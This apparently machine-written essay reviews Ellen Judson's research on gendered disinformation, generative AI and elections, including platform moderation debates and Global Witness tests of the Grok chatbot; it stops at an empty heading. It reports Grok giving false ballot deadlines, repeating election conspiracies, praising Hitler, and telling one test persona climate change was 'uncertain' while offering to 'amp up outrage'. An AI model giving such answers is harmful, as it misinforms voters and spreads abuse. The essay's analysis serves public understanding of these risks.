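# Ellen Judson on generative AI, elections and information ecosystems

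## Who Ellen Judson is and her earlier work on disinformation

Ellen Judson is a British researcher who studies disinformation and technology policy. She worked at the London think tank Demos in the early 2020s and later at the campaign group Global Witness. She is known mainly for her studies of how online campaigns push women out of politics. More recently, she has also published work on generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. This work includes *Synthetic Politics*, a 2024 report on generative AI and democracy, and tests of the chatbot Grok during that year's elections.

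Before she turned to generative AI, Judson spent years studying campaigns that did their damage with rumours, jokes and insults, many of which nobody could have proved false. That background is unusual, because much of the worry about AI and elections concerns fakes that people will mistake for the truth. Judging what changes when fakes are easier to make requires some account of what the older methods could do, and she helped to write one. Most of the texts she worked on have several authors or came out under an employer's name, and she has made few personal statements on AI, so each view needs careful attribution.

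Before joining Demos, Judson campaigned for the protection of civilians in conflict zones and worked on policy to prevent mass atrocities, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Ellen Judson*. At Demos she joined the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media (CASM), the think tank's digital research hub. She was a senior researcher in November 2021, according to the witness list in the Petitions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021), and lead researcher by May 2022, according to the Public Bill Committee's *Online Safety Bill* (2022). An undated staff profile, The Org's *Ellen Judson*, says she led the hub. Elizabeth Seger was its director by February 2024, according to the Carnegie Council's *Elizabeth Seger*, so Judson had probably stopped leading it before then. The Org also lists Global Witness among her employers, without dates, and the Grok tests show she was there in 2024. On her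 Bluesky profile in July 2025, Judson called herself a "disinformation investigator" and named no employer.

Some terms recur throughout her work. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. Misinformation is the same kind of content spread without that intent. For example, a bogus cure is disinformation when its inventor posts it, and misinformation when a relative who believes it forwards it. Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that generative AI has made or altered. A deepfake is a synthetic image, audio clip or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. An information ecosystem is all the people, media, platforms and tools through which a public gets and judges information.

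### The study of Poland and the Philippines

Judson's main early subject was gendered disinformation, meaning campaigns that use gender stereotypes, rumour and abuse to discredit people, mostly women, in public life. *Engendering Hate* (2020), by Judson, Atay and three colleagues, looked for it on Twitter in Poland and the Philippines. The National Democratic Institute, a US organisation that supports democracy abroad, commissioned the study, and Demos published it. Poland's government at the time, led by the conservative nationalist Law and Justice party, contested abortion and LGBT rights. The president of the Philippines, Rodrigo Duterte, joked about rape in public, and his critics faced harassment, lawsuits and arrest.

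The researchers were looking for "state-aligned" material, meaning posts from people who belong to a state or share its interests, whether or not the state directed them. State direction is hard to prove, since many users may sincerely repeat a line that suits the government, so the team worked from networks of accounts. Local experts listed accounts with heavy influence on political discussion, most of them aligned with the state in some way. The team collected tweets from these accounts, from the accounts they followed and from a random 10% of their followers. It kept only tweets that contained both words from the local experts' lexicon of political and gendered terms and a name or phrase tied to a likely target. Researchers read the remaining tweets, marked the gendered disinformation, sorted it by theme and then mapped who had shared it.

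The maps show that sharing of gendered disinformation was more concentrated in the Philippines than in Poland. In the Philippines, a tight cluster of mostly pro-Duterte bloggers and influencers made up 13% of users but 61% of sharers, so its members were about ten times as likely to share it as other users. In Poland, the cluster with the highest concentration of sharers held 22% of users and 37% of sharers, so its members were only about twice as likely to share it as other users. The sharers there also had links to many influential accounts outside their own group. In both countries, well-connected groups of accounts with fairly small followings spread more gendered disinformation than the followers of popular politicians did.

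Judson and her colleagues built their sample around state-aligned accounts, so, as they acknowledge, these figures cannot show that such accounts produce most gendered disinformation. The counts are also small. In the Philippines, they were eight of the influential accounts and 216 of their friends and followers. Few Poles used Twitter, and much of the political argument in the Philippines took place on Facebook. The researchers call the result a snapshot, which seems right.

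The content varied less than the networks did. Judson and colleagues reduced it to six "rules", phrased as instructions to a player: convince others that women are devious, denounce them as too stupid for public life, make them afraid to talk back, praise them for being sexy but condemn them for being sexual, show that strong men will save them, and demonise the values they hold. Polish users called women politicians traitors, and Aleksandra Dulkiewicz, the mayor of Gdańsk, reported a faked photograph of herself in a Nazi helmet. Few people had access to an AI image generator at the time. Philippine users called women journalists "presstitutes". When a Polish woman blocked her abusers, they cited the block as proof that she was a coward or an enemy of free speech.

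One episode shows how an insult spreads. In June 2019 a male politician in the Philippines called the vice-president, Leni Robredo, *boba*, a slur for a stupid woman. An influential account defended him in four tweets, which together drew 727 likes and 139 retweets. Another user wrote that the government had now confirmed what everyone had long been saying. The politician soon apologised, but by then the insult had an official's authority behind it, and news reports repeated it to people who had missed the original.

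### Why a test of truth misses the harm

Judson and colleagues concluded from this material that such campaigns rely on emotion, rumour and stereotype as well as falsehood, so fact-checking alone cannot solve the problem.

The case of Leila de Lima illustrates the argument. De Lima, a Philippine senator and critic of Duterte, faced criminal allegations and a story about an affair. A witness at a hearing claimed that de Lima and her partner used to feed each other bananas. Twitter users began calling her the "saba queen" (*saba* is a word for banana).

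A fact-checker who took this up might have to rate it "unproven", because the affair is a private matter and perhaps nobody outside it can establish whether it happened. The story would then keep circulating. If the affair did happen, a verdict of "true" would help de Lima's attackers. Neither verdict would settle whether she had committed a crime or whether her policies were sound, though the posts invited conclusions about both. One user responded to her position on a policy by asking whether *saba* had done this to her brain, a question that a fact-checker could not rate. Another seemed to defend her but still passed the story on, writing that people make mistakes because of love and sex and that de Lima was only one of them. A search for her name would have missed many such posts because they used the nickname instead.

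In a plainer case, critics accused Robredo of a multiplication error when she spoke about the cost of rice. She may have made one, but a fact-checker could confirm the error without addressing the inference that she was a woman with no brain.

Some of the stories about Robredo could be corrected. After rumours of boyfriends and a pregnancy, she made a series of Facebook videos rebutting the claims one at a time. Judson and colleagues call fact-checking important but "not a panacea", particularly where an attack consists of value judgements or concerns someone's character. In its summary of the study, which a later catalogue lists as Krasodomski-Jones, Atay and colleagues (2022), *Engendering hate*, Demos more bluntly calls existing responses such as fact-checking "ineffective in solving this problem". The milder wording fits the evidence better, because the researchers classified tweets and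 mapped the people who shared them but did not measure how corrections affect readers. Their case against relying on fact-checks is based on which kinds of statement can be fact-checked, and it is a strong argument on that point.

### The policy brief of 2021

Judson carried the argument into policy with *Gendered disinformation* (July 2021), a brief for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German foundation close to the Green party. She gave six reasons why liberal democracies need to respond: gendered disinformation is a weapon, it threatens individuals, it threatens democracy, it threatens security and human rights, it feeds on existing prejudice, and both people and machines struggle to recognise it. The last two explain why responding is hard more than why it is necessary. Gendered disinformation harms democracy, she argued, by limiting women's participation. Some women leave public life,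 others stay but withdraw from social media, and others never enter because they expect the abuse.

She went further than the 2020 study in explaining why this disinformation is hard to recognise. Attackers send pictures of egg cartons to taunt women as mere "reproducers", or swap a character in a term of abuse so that keyword filters miss it. Some disinformation borrows the language of protecting women from violence, so it looks much like the posts that oppose it. A moderator who does not know the local politics has little chance of recognising these attacks.

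Her Polish case is about the meaning of words. State-aligned campaigns equated "women's rights" with "abortion", and "abortion" with "killing children". Public institutions repeated the claim that LGBT is an ideology and not people, and some towns declared themselves "LGBT-free zones". Judson argues that such campaigns not only persuade people of something untrue but also make aggression against a group, and limits on its rights, seem permissible.

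The British case is a collection of incidents. Anti-abortion campaigners put up graphic posters in the constituency of a pregnant MP who supported abortion rights. Conspiracy theorists accused a black woman MP of editing video footage and lying about racism. A fake BBC account reported an interview about sexism that a party leader had never given, a simple fabrication that a fact-check would adequately address. Together, the incidents are weaker evidence of organised campaigns than the Polish material, and Judson acknowledged in a note that a recent study had found no such campaign against the UK home secretary.

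Judson doubted that the laws being prepared would address the problem. The British proposals gave special protection to content "of democratic importance", which could include attacks on a woman's political decisions. In Poland the disinformation served the ruling party, so she ruled out government legislation as the remedy. The EU's planned Digital Services Act looked likely to cover only illegal content. She preferred new EU guidance on a code of practice, because it extended the code from "verifiably false or misleading information" to manipulative techniques in general, but she complained that it overlooked how severely some techniques, such as deepfakes, affect women.

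The brief ends with demands sorted by whether they prevent gendered disinformation, reduce its spread or soften its effects. Judson called on governments to set design standards for platforms, reserve part of any tax on digital services for work against online gender-based violence, build early warning systems and train police to handle reports of threats. She wanted platforms to test how design choices affect abuse before adopting them, open their data to researchers, let users report many posts at once and explain the context, and pay for more human moderators. She asked news organisations to avoid amplifying fringe stories and to support fact-checking. She wanted charities and campaigners to offer safety training, track the long-term effects and stop expecting targets to manage the problem by "not engaging".

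### Legitimate criticism and the width of the definition

*Engendering Hate* defines gendered disinformation as material that attacks or undermines people on the basis of their gender and "weaponises gendered narratives" for political, social or economic ends. This definition does not require a falsehood. The US Department of State's *Gendered Disinformation* uses a narrower one, which requires the narratives to be "false or misleading". The wider definition could let a politician's allies apply the label to anyone who criticises her harshly, even if the criticism is true or plainly an opinion, and a platform that acts on the label would then be removing political speech.

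Judson and colleagues anticipated this. They exclude sincere individual criticism of women in politics, and sincere gendered opinions, unless people use them to attack women or to reinforce a wider campaign. They argue that without this exclusion, opponents could dismiss every complaint about gendered disinformation as an attempt to silence distasteful opinions, and women in public life would be exempt from democratic criticism. They distinguish the cases by the manner of the criticism, its intended and actual effect, any covert motive, and the wider story it supports, but admit that the line "may not always be easy to draw".

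This answers the objection in principle, but much of the objection still holds in practice, because no one can tell from a tweet alone why it was posted or what effect it had. In the Philippine sample, 17 tweets repeated the *boba* insult alongside a news report, without comment. The researchers conceded that the intention was hard to discern, but still held that these tweets helped to normalise the insult. A tweet from someone who merely found the story newsworthy would look the same in the data.

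In June 2022, Judson gave evidence to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2022) on the Online Safety Bill, which set out platforms' duties and was then before the UK Parliament. When the chair asked whether the bill damaged freedom of speech, she answered "Definitely", and added that as written it could. The bill relied heavily on content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions to remove, label, demote or leave up what users post, and she feared that this would reward platforms for taking down too much. She noted that automated systems already over-moderated posts by LGBT people and black creators. She did not consider the existing arrangement neutral either, because commercial interests were deciding who got to say what.

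She proposed holding platforms accountable for their own decisions and the measurable results, instead of arguing over categories of harmful content. That would cover what their systems promote, what earns advertising money, and how easily someone can open an account and immediately send abuse to a stranger. Regulators would not have to rule on whether a given tweet about de Lima is disinformation. This approach is in tension with the brief of the year before, in which she had also asked platforms to prohibit gendered disinformation in their terms of service and to remove accounts and content rapidly, even in private channels. To enforce such a ban, a platform has to decide, post by post, which criticism is legitimate.

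## The 2024 report on generative AI and democracy

On 8 October 2023, the opening day of the Labour Party's conference in Liverpool, a pseudonymous account on X posted a recording of a man swearing at a staff member. The voice sounded like Keir Starmer's, then leader of the opposition, and the account insisted that it was his. The fact-checking charity Full Fact reported that the clip had more than 1.5 million views by 11 October (*No evidence that audio clip of Keir Starmer ... is genuine*, 2023). Nobody knows how many people heard it, because one person can account for several views and copies also circulated on Facebook.

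The clip's origin was very hard to establish. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, rated it 75% likely to be manipulated. Its chief executive, Ben Colman, said in The Record's *UK opposition leader targeted by AI-generated fake audio smear* that the company had only a re-encoded copy of a copy, and that it always gives a probability rather than a verdict because it never knows for certain how a file was made. Colman also thought the creator had added background noise to evade detection.

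Full Fact could not verify the clip either. It contained no names or identifiable sounds that might tie it to a place or time. Audio producer Mike Russell found none of the glitches that AI tools can leave, and some of his tests suggested the recording was real. But he also cloned Starmer's voice very realistically, so the lack of glitches proved little. Full Fact could not tell whether the clip came from AI, an editor or an impersonator, and concluded only that there was no evidence it was genuine.

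The Record went further and reported that a British government analysis had confirmed the clip to be fake. Nobody outside government could check that analysis, and the security minister, Tom Tugendhat, did not respond when Full Fact asked for the basis of his own assessment. The best public evidence comes from the account's earlier posts. It had claimed that Starmer backed the death penalty in an interview, though he has long opposed it. It then posted a picture of what looked like a BBC News report of his comments, but the BBC was discussing chess at the time shown.

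Labour officials asked X to take the clip down and X ignored them, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *Battle With X Over Starmer Deepfake Highlights UK Election Worry* (2024). X left it up because it could not prove that the recording was fake, according to a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *The impact of deepfakes on the UK general election* (2024). X's policy prohibited misleading synthetic or manipulated media, but it also allowed the company to leave material up when it could not reliably tell whether someone had altered or fabricated it, which made more convincing fakes less likely to be removed.

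X did have some reason to be cautious. If platforms removed every recording that a politician called fake, politicians could get genuine ones removed. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake once the public knows that fakes are common.

A few months after the clip appeared, Demos and University College London published *Synthetic Politics* (2024), a report on how democracies should prepare for such material. It notes that AI-generated audio of politicians had already gone viral and that chatbots had given wrong information about elections. APO, an Australian library of policy research, lists Judson, Kiran Basavaraj, Hannah Perry and the philosophers Sarah Fisher and Jeffrey Howard among its authors. These credits do not show who wrote which part, so none of the report's views can be attributed to Judson alone.

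### Truth, equality and non-violence

The group considered how generative AI could affect three democratic values: truth, equality and non-violence. This scope is broader than whether voters will believe fakes, and can include the rumours and insults that Judson had studied for years.

Truth matters in an election because voters need roughly accurate beliefs about the candidates and about how to vote. A fake recording does damage when someone invents an event, other people believe it, and some of them vote accordingly. A chatbot can misinform voters without anyone trying to deceive them. For example, a voter might ask which documents to take to the polling station, get a fluent but wrong answer, and have to go home without voting. Because the conversation is private, no opponent or fact-checker is there to correct the answer. Demos later returned to the problem in *Electoral Hallucinations*,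 which tested five chatbots and AI text services on a single day.

Equality requires that people can take part in politics on similar terms. Judson's earlier work described how abuse undermines this by driving women out of public life or deterring them from entering it. Generative AI makes it much easier to create intimate deepfakes, a form of abuse that puts a real person's likeness into sexual material without consent. *Moderating Synthetic Content* (Fisher, Howard and Kira, 2024) cites intimate deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift, which drew 47 million views in January 2024. That paper is separate from the Demos report, though Fisher and Howard worked on both. Such images can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows they are fake. Detection may also protect women less well, since the paper cites research in which detection tools performed worse on deepfakes of women.

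The group describes non-violence as a commitment to manage disagreements through respectful engagement and voting instead of force, and to respect election results and the peaceful transfer of power. A fake could weaken that commitment by persuading the losing side that the winners cheated. Two days before Slovakia's election of 30 September 2023, audio clips appeared in which an opposition party leader and a journalist seemed to plot to buy votes. Both denied it, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation, as Full Fact noted. Slovak law banned campaign announcements in the media during those two days, which made a public rebuttal difficult, according to The Record. Anyone who believed the clips had a false reason to distrust the result. Violence takes much more than distrust, usually including leaders who encourage it, so this is the least direct of the three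 harms.

The group wrote more about what generative AI might do than about damage it had already done. It said that generative AI "may revolutionise" political information by making it more relevant and participatory, but could also make it more manipulative, confusing and dangerous. It also asked UK policymakers to fund independent research into the volume, type and potential effects of synthetic content before the elections, which suggests that it did not think anyone yet had good figures. Its two sets of proposals are roughly ordered by urgency. Action Plan 1 addresses "acute risks" to democratic integrity, meaning that elections and public debate work as democratic values require, and Action Plan 2 addresses the "fundamental risks" over a longer period.

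### The two action plans

Action Plan 1 aims to reduce the production and spread of harmful synthetic content, and to equip users so that any that still reaches them does less harm.

Production is mainly a matter for AI developers. They can train a model to refuse some requests, filter its output, and give it standing instructions for every user. In 2024, for example, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would refer people with certain questions about US voting to an authoritative website, and that its image generator would decline to depict real people, including candidates. Fisher and colleagues explain why such guardrails don't always work. Users keep finding requests that get round them. When a developer releases a model openly, other people can remove the guardrails during further development, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. Guardrails also tend to allow openly fictional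 scenes, which a user can then post as fact. Language models also invent some falsehoods unprompted, without any ill will from the user.

Provenance marking takes effect after content has left the tool. The developer builds a watermark into an image or recording, or attaches data about how it was made, and a platform's software reads the mark and shows users a label. Meta announced such a scheme in April 2024, with an "AI info" label for content that carries industry-standard signals or whose uploader says they used AI.

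Watermarking depends on everyone in the chain cooperating. Some developers will not mark their output, and Mishcon de Reya reported that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, acknowledged in February 2024 that people could remove invisible markers. If AI did produce the Starmer clip, a watermark would have had to survive the re-encoding and any noise the creator added. A missing mark is therefore no evidence that a recording is genuine, and people used to seeing labels may trust an unlabelled fake more than they otherwise would. Fisher and colleagues discuss a proposal to require developers to supply a reliable detection tool before releasing a generator to the public. This would help with mainstream products but not with those from developers who ignored the rule.

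The group accepted that a general labelling rule would be hard to enforce, because detection of AI-generated content is not very accurate. It still wanted users to have tools to label their own content when they post it, and to flag other people's content that they suspect is AI-generated. Voluntary labels suit honest users, such as a satirist who does not want a joke to mislead anyone. They would not have stopped the account that posted the Starmer clip, whose owner had declared support for "smear tactics" in an earlier post. Partisans could also misuse flagging by reporting genuine footage that embarrasses their own side. By June 2024 X had joined Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies in an accord against deceptive AI in elections, but such a pledge does not help a platform recognise a fake.

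The group also found a gap in British regulation. The EU had published draft guidelines on election integrity under its Digital Services Act, which was still a plan when Judson wrote her 2021 brief. In the UK, no single regulator was responsible for democratic integrity online. Ofcom, the communications regulator, dealt with content that was illegal or harmful to children, while other bodies handled equality and elections. A fake that broke no law and targeted adult voters could be outside every regulator's remit. The group wanted the research on synthetic content to guide the development of proper oversight. Such research takes time, so it would probably have helped regulators more with later elections than with those of 2024.

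In a separate campaign in April 2024, Demos published an open letter asking UK parties to adopt a code of practice on generative AI. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2024) signed the letter and repeated the call in May. Two of the code's four commitments were to avoid producing materially misleading content with generative AI and to clearly label any non-trivial use. Parties are easier to hold to a promise than anonymous accounts because they have reputations to protect, but a party that kept to the code could still benefit from what its unofficial supporters posted.

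Action Plan 2 is more hopeful. It explores how generative AI could strengthen the three values, from helping more people take part in democracy to improving how key information institutions work. Fisher and colleagues also suggest that the technology could provide accessible summaries of political disputes, laws and policy documents, or images that help people understand the victims of an injustice. These uses all depend on accuracy. A summary of a long bill is most useful to people who will never read the bill, and they are also the least likely to notice mistakes in the summary. The wrong answers that worried the group in the short term are therefore also an obstacle to its long-term plan.

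Demos followed the report with another paper, *Generative AI and Democracy*, at the start of the 2024 general election campaign. It again looked at near-term and long-term remedies, and mentioned polling in which over 60% of the public were concerned about AI-generated content and deepfakes.

### Whether synthetic content needs special rules

Labels and watermarks treat synthetic content as a separate category, but this does not mean platforms should do so when deciding what to remove. Fisher and colleagues argue that removal should depend only on the harm a post does or risks. Judson did not co-write their paper, so it is not evidence of her view.

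Fisher and colleagues begin with the simplest special rule, a complete ban on synthetic content. Platforms could not enforce a ban because they cannot reliably detect such content. A ban would also remove much that is valuable, since people use generative AI to express themselves and inform others. Fisher and colleagues accept that harmful content might one day outweigh the rest enough to justify a ban, but think it premature to assume so.

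Most platforms had chosen narrower rules. Meta's original policy covered only AI-made videos in which people appeared to say words they had not said. It did not cover audio, so it did not apply to the Slovak clips. Meta widened the policy after criticism from its own Oversight Board and others. X promised to lean towards removing misleading media in borderline cases, which seems inconsistent with its treatment of the Starmer clip. TikTok's bans included fake crisis events and the likenesses of private adults used without permission. YouTube removed manipulated video where it posed "a serious risk of egregious harm", the same threshold it applied to other misinformation.

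Fisher and colleagues test these policies with an example from May 2024, when Google's AI search summaries advised people to eat at least one small rock a day. Suppose one user copies that sentence from a chatbot and another writes the same sentence unaided. If readers do not know where either post came from, the two are equally likely to be believed and to hurt someone. A platform that removes only the first is acting arbitrarily. The same reasoning applies to a fake recording of a politician, whether it comes from a voice-cloning tool or a good mimic.

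The special rules also miss harms that involve no deception. Fisher and colleagues discuss an AI-generated image, posted during the conflict in Gaza, of a city destroyed by explosions in the shape of a Star of David. A cartoon version would fool nobody but could still denigrate Jews. An intimate deepfake can be used to harass a woman even when everyone knows it is fake. Judson and colleagues had made a similar argument in *Engendering Hate*, that judging content by whether it is true misses much of the damage. To cover every such case, a platform would have to duplicate its whole rulebook for AI. Fisher and colleagues think it simpler to apply the existing rules on misinformation, elections, harassment and hate speech to all content, and to improve them where they are weak.

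The argument is more complicated when the audience knows that AI produced the content. A label can turn a fake recording of a politician into satire, so the platform may have no reason to remove it. A label on text may instead lead some readers to believe a claim, because people often expect language models to produce truths. Labels do little for the target of an intimate deepfake, and Fisher and colleagues support a blanket ban on those. In each case, a moderator considers the post's probable effect and what the person sharing it is doing. Someone who reposts a hateful image to condemn it should have the same protection whether or not AI produced the image.

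Fisher and colleagues hold that platforms should remove speech only when it is wrongfully harmful, meaning that the speaker had a duty not to post it. On this view, the method of production should not matter, but it can matter whether a human being is speaking. A bot has no duties and no right to free speech, so a platform needs less justification for removing its posts than for removing a person's, though the bot's audience may still have an interest in what it posts. The bot's owner has a duty to keep it within the rules.

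I think the argument about removal succeeds, but it would have settled less about the Starmer clip than one might expect.

In their view, nobody needed to find out whether software, an editor or an impersonator had produced the clip, a question that Full Fact could not answer. A moderator would still have had to decide whether Starmer said the words, because a genuine recording of a party leader abusing staff would be legitimate news. X's excuse therefore still holds, because its clause covered media altered or fabricated by any means. Platforms do have options short of removal, however. TikTok's rules, for instance, allowed it to keep unverified claims out of its recommendations.

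The quantity of synthetic content is a more serious difficulty. Fisher and colleagues accept that generative AI "massively increases the problem", and a rule that assesses posts one at a time can be fair to each of them and still fail if there are too many to assess. One of the paper's reviewers worried that a mass of individually harmless synthetic posts could distort people's view of reality. Fisher and colleagues reply that human-made content can do this too. Someone who sees only genuine videos of angry student protests will get a false idea of students. That shows that platforms have a general duty to choose carefully what they promote, but not that their existing systems can cope with a much larger supply. Evidence that one tool produced thousands of posts might also help a platform find a coordinated campaign.

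Feeney's *Facing Fakes*, a paper for the Centre for Policy Studies, applies the same principle to legislation, arguing that the law should look at the content itself and not at how it was made. *Regulatory innovations*, from the EU-funded research project SOLARIS, also recommends a harm-based approach, combined with media literacy and coordination between institutions.

Labels can still be useful. Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, concludes that public platforms should enforce a duty to label synthetic content, which goes further than the voluntary tools in the Demos report. Her position is consistent with the joint paper, because readers can have an interest in knowing where a post came from even when the platform has no reason to remove it. Someone reading an essay that disputes climate change, for example, would want to know whether an oil lobbyist, a climatologist or a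 chatbot wrote it. But a label about origin is a poor guide to accuracy. Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media Policy* points out that an AI-generated infographic may present its data correctly, while a cleverly cropped real photograph can mislead.

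## Tests of the Grok chatbot and judgements on platform rules

Chatbot users already know that software wrote the answers, so labelling them as AI-generated would add little. But users have no way to tell whether an answer is accurate or fair. In 2024, before both the British and American elections, Global Witness examined this problem in Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X.

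The British investigation came first. Grok had been available in the UK only since May, two months before the vote on 4 July. It could draft posts for users as well as answer questions, and Global Witness' *New investigation reveals political bias on X's AI chatbot* reported a political slant in the tweets it suggested. A slanted draft can reach more people than a slanted answer, because if the user posts it, others read it as the user's opinion without knowing that a chatbot wrote it. Judson's part in this investigation is unconfirmed.

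Her part in the American report is clearer, because WIRED magazine named her as the lead researcher. Global Witness published the report, *Conspiracy and toxicity*, on 29 August 2024. When asked political questions, Grok had repeated conspiracy theories about elections and made toxic claims about both Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, which a simple partisan bias probably would not explain.

X had already changed Grok by then, for another reason. After Joe Biden withdrew from the race in July, Grok wrongly told users that the deadline for changing the ballot had passed in some states, which cast doubt on whether Harris could appear on those ballots. Schroeder and Haller report in *Grok AI* that it kept giving this answer for more than a week. Election officials from several states complained, and X began directing people with election questions to vote.gov, the federal government's voting website.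 News of the change was out by 27 August, two days before Global Witness published, so the officials deserve the credit. The fix was also narrow, because a link to voting information can help someone who has the wrong deadline but does not correct an insult or a theory about a stolen election.

### How posts become answers

Grok draws on public material, mainly from X. When a user asks what sort of person a candidate is, Grok can gather recent posts about the candidate and write a reply based on those posts and its training. Someone who reads an abusive post on X can see which account posted it and allow for a stranger's grudge. Grok's reply may repeat the abuse without showing where it came from, so that it reads as the chatbot's own assessment.

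The *boba* insult in the Philippines gained authority from a politician and a wider audience from news reports. A chatbot can supply both.

Researchers and journalists disagree somewhat about how much of this comes from the posts. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in replies to users. Beacken and Becker (2025) argue that Grok was reproducing antisemitic language that already circulated on X and elsewhere, not glitching at random. PolitiFact also points to the company's decisions, since programmers under Musk's direction had been trying to rid Grok's replies of "woke ideology". The timing supports PolitiFact, because the replies appeared days after Musk announced an improved Grok, and the posts on X can hardly have become much worse in a few days. The company also reversed some of its changes afterwards. Probably the posts supplied the language and the company's changes made Grok more likely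 to use it.

Grok still had this problem when Britain held elections in May 2026. It gave false answers about "record-high" immigration, and a Cambridge expert thought it was "just echoing information" from the party Reform UK and its supporters, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026).

Results also depend on which version and mode of Grok a tester uses. *Just Asking Questions* (2025), an academic comparison of how chatbots handle conspiracy theories, found that most answers described the theory and called it a conspiracy theory. Grok-2 Mini in "Fun Mode", a jokier setting, instead tended to avoid saying whether a theory was true, and it pointed users to sources that promoted the theory. X released Grok-2 Mini on 14 August 2024, after the British vote and two weeks before the American report, so Global Witness may have tested different models in its investigations of the two elections.

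Chatbots can also answer the same question differently each time. One toxic reply shows that Grok could produce such a reply, but testers would have to repeat the question many times to measure how often it did.

Such tests also cannot show how many voters saw these answers or changed their minds because of them. The UK's AI Security Institute found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had looked to chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. That figure covers every chatbot, and at the time only X's paying subscribers could use Grok. Schroeder and Haller write that the ballot error led to "widespread confusion among users", but they give no measurement. The tests are good evidence that X offered its customers an unreliable source of political information, but very weak evidence about its effect on votes.

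In December 2025 Global Witness published another test of chatbots, run during the COP30 climate conference with questions about climate change. Judson is not named in the full account, Global Witness' *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), or in the press release, Global Witness' *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies, denial and disinformation* (2025), so this is later work by the organisation and not evidence of her views. The testers approached ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok as two invented users, neither of whom said anything about the climate. One liked scientists and trusted mainstream media, while the other believed that Covid-19 was not real and preferred online influencers.

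Grok gave the first user reasonable information, but it told the second that the climate crisis was "uncertain", recommended climate deniers as "truth-tellers" and offered to "amp up outrage" in draft posts. ChatGPT also named some deniers, but with warnings, and Meta AI treated the two users much the same. Grok's answers changed partly because the second user had asked for influencers. That does not excuse its claim that a UN agency had projected a 15% calorie shortfall under net zero, which Global Witness could not find. Neither xAI nor OpenAI responded to the findings.

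### The bot-like accounts

Before the British election, Global Witness also looked on X for bots, accounts run by software that pass for people. Manipulation with bots is a much older practice and needs no deepfakes and hardly any original writing. Global Witness searched accounts that had used hashtags about migration and climate change since 22 May, when the prime minister called the election, and took at most 500 tweets for each hashtag.

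Outsiders can seldom prove that an account is a bot, so the investigators looked for warning signs. These included more than 200 tweets in a day, retweets making up over 90% of an account's output, fewer than 1,000 followers, a name ending in a long string of numbers, and no photograph of the owner. To become a candidate, an account had to show at least three signs, including near-constant tweeting. The investigators then checked each candidate by hand and dropped any that a real person seemed to control.

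The ten remaining accounts had together posted more than 60,000 tweets in a few weeks, and Global Witness estimated that people had seen these 150 million times. Eight of the ten openly supported or opposed a party. Some spread violent Islamophobia and homophobia, and some claimed that climate change was a hoax or that vaccines had caused a "genocide". X did not reply to the findings.

The estimate of views may be too high. It averages about 2,500 views per tweet, which is a lot for accounts that mostly retweet and may have few followers. Global Witness does not explain how it made the estimate. If it credited the accounts with every view of a popular post that they had only retweeted, most of those views would have happened without the retweet.

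The search method also partly explains the political balance of the ten accounts. Early on, the investigators noticed that the accounts they suspected often used #labourlosing, so they added that hashtag to the search. It turned up five accounts, all promoting Reform UK. Adding a different hashtag might have turned up supporters of another party. Global Witness found no evidence that any UK party was paying for or using bots.

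A follow-up in late July covered 45 accounts, about 610,000 posts and more than four billion views, according to The Star's *Bot-like accounts on X fuel US political conspiracies, watchdog says*. Some of the accounts had started posting about American politics. After a gunman tried to kill Trump, accounts that had backed Reform UK blamed Biden without evidence, while others that supported Labour suggested that Trump had staged the attack. When Harris became the likely Democratic candidate, some accounts posted racist comments and what Global Witness called "gendered disinformation tropes". Judson had studied gendered disinformation at Demos, but that overlap is not enough to credit her with either study. Global Witness's account of the first does not name her, and the news report on the second quotes a colleague, Ava Lee.

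Even if the true number of views was far lower, these ten accounts were spreading abuse and conspiracy theories at a rate few people could match, mostly by retweeting. A platform that acted only against deepfakes would not have acted against any of them. Global Witness warned that generative AI would make the problem worse by supplying cheap text that seems human.

However, it is dangerous to suspect bots too quickly. The BBC's *Bot or not*, a report on accounts that support Reform UK, found that some profiles other users had accused of being bots were genuine. A politician's opponents can use the accusation to dismiss real voters, much as the liar's dividend lets people dismiss real recordings.

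### Judson on the Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect users against foreign interference, which can include a foreign state's use of bots. To apply that rule to the ten accounts, X would need to know who ran them, which Global Witness could not find out. X has information that outsiders lack, but an account run by a foreign government may post exactly the same things as one run by an obsessive supporter in the UK.

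Judson raised this difficulty in general terms on her personal Bluesky account on 16 December 2024, when Ofcom published its first policy statement under the Act. She wrote that platforms would have to identify illegal content to comply, and that "this can't be done at scale" for many of the "priority offences", the crimes to which the Act gives special weight. Whether a post is criminal often depends on who wrote it and why, and a platform has to judge millions of posts without a trial.

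She also found it "so disappointing" that the Act limited platforms' risk assessments to illegal content, which she blamed on the Act rather than Ofcom. On this reading, a platform could complete its assessment without considering most of what Grok produced in 2024, because it is usually lawful to insult a candidate or repeat a theory about a stolen election. The EU's Digital Services Act is broader and requires platforms to mitigate the risks they pose to elections.

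The narrower law has a good defence on grounds of free expression. Parliament debates and defines crimes in public, and courts decide what the definitions mean. A duty to reduce lawful but harmful speech would leave companies and a regulator to decide which political opinions do too much harm, and a company facing a large fine would probably remove too much. Judson made part of this argument to MPs in 2022. In December 2024 she called the Act a missed opportunity to put rights at its heart, and was glad that Ofcom recognised content moderation as an exercise of platforms' own freedom of expression.

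Her two concerns are compatible if a wider risk assessment covers how a service works rather than which posts it should delete, which is roughly what she proposed in 2022. X would then have to examine, for example, whether Grok turns strangers' insults into statements of fact, and could fix this without removing anyone's posts. But a regulator would still have to decide when the fix was good enough, and for a chatbot that discusses politics this means judging its political answers. The free-expression objection therefore still applies to a design rule, though less strongly.

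### Meta's announcement of January 2025

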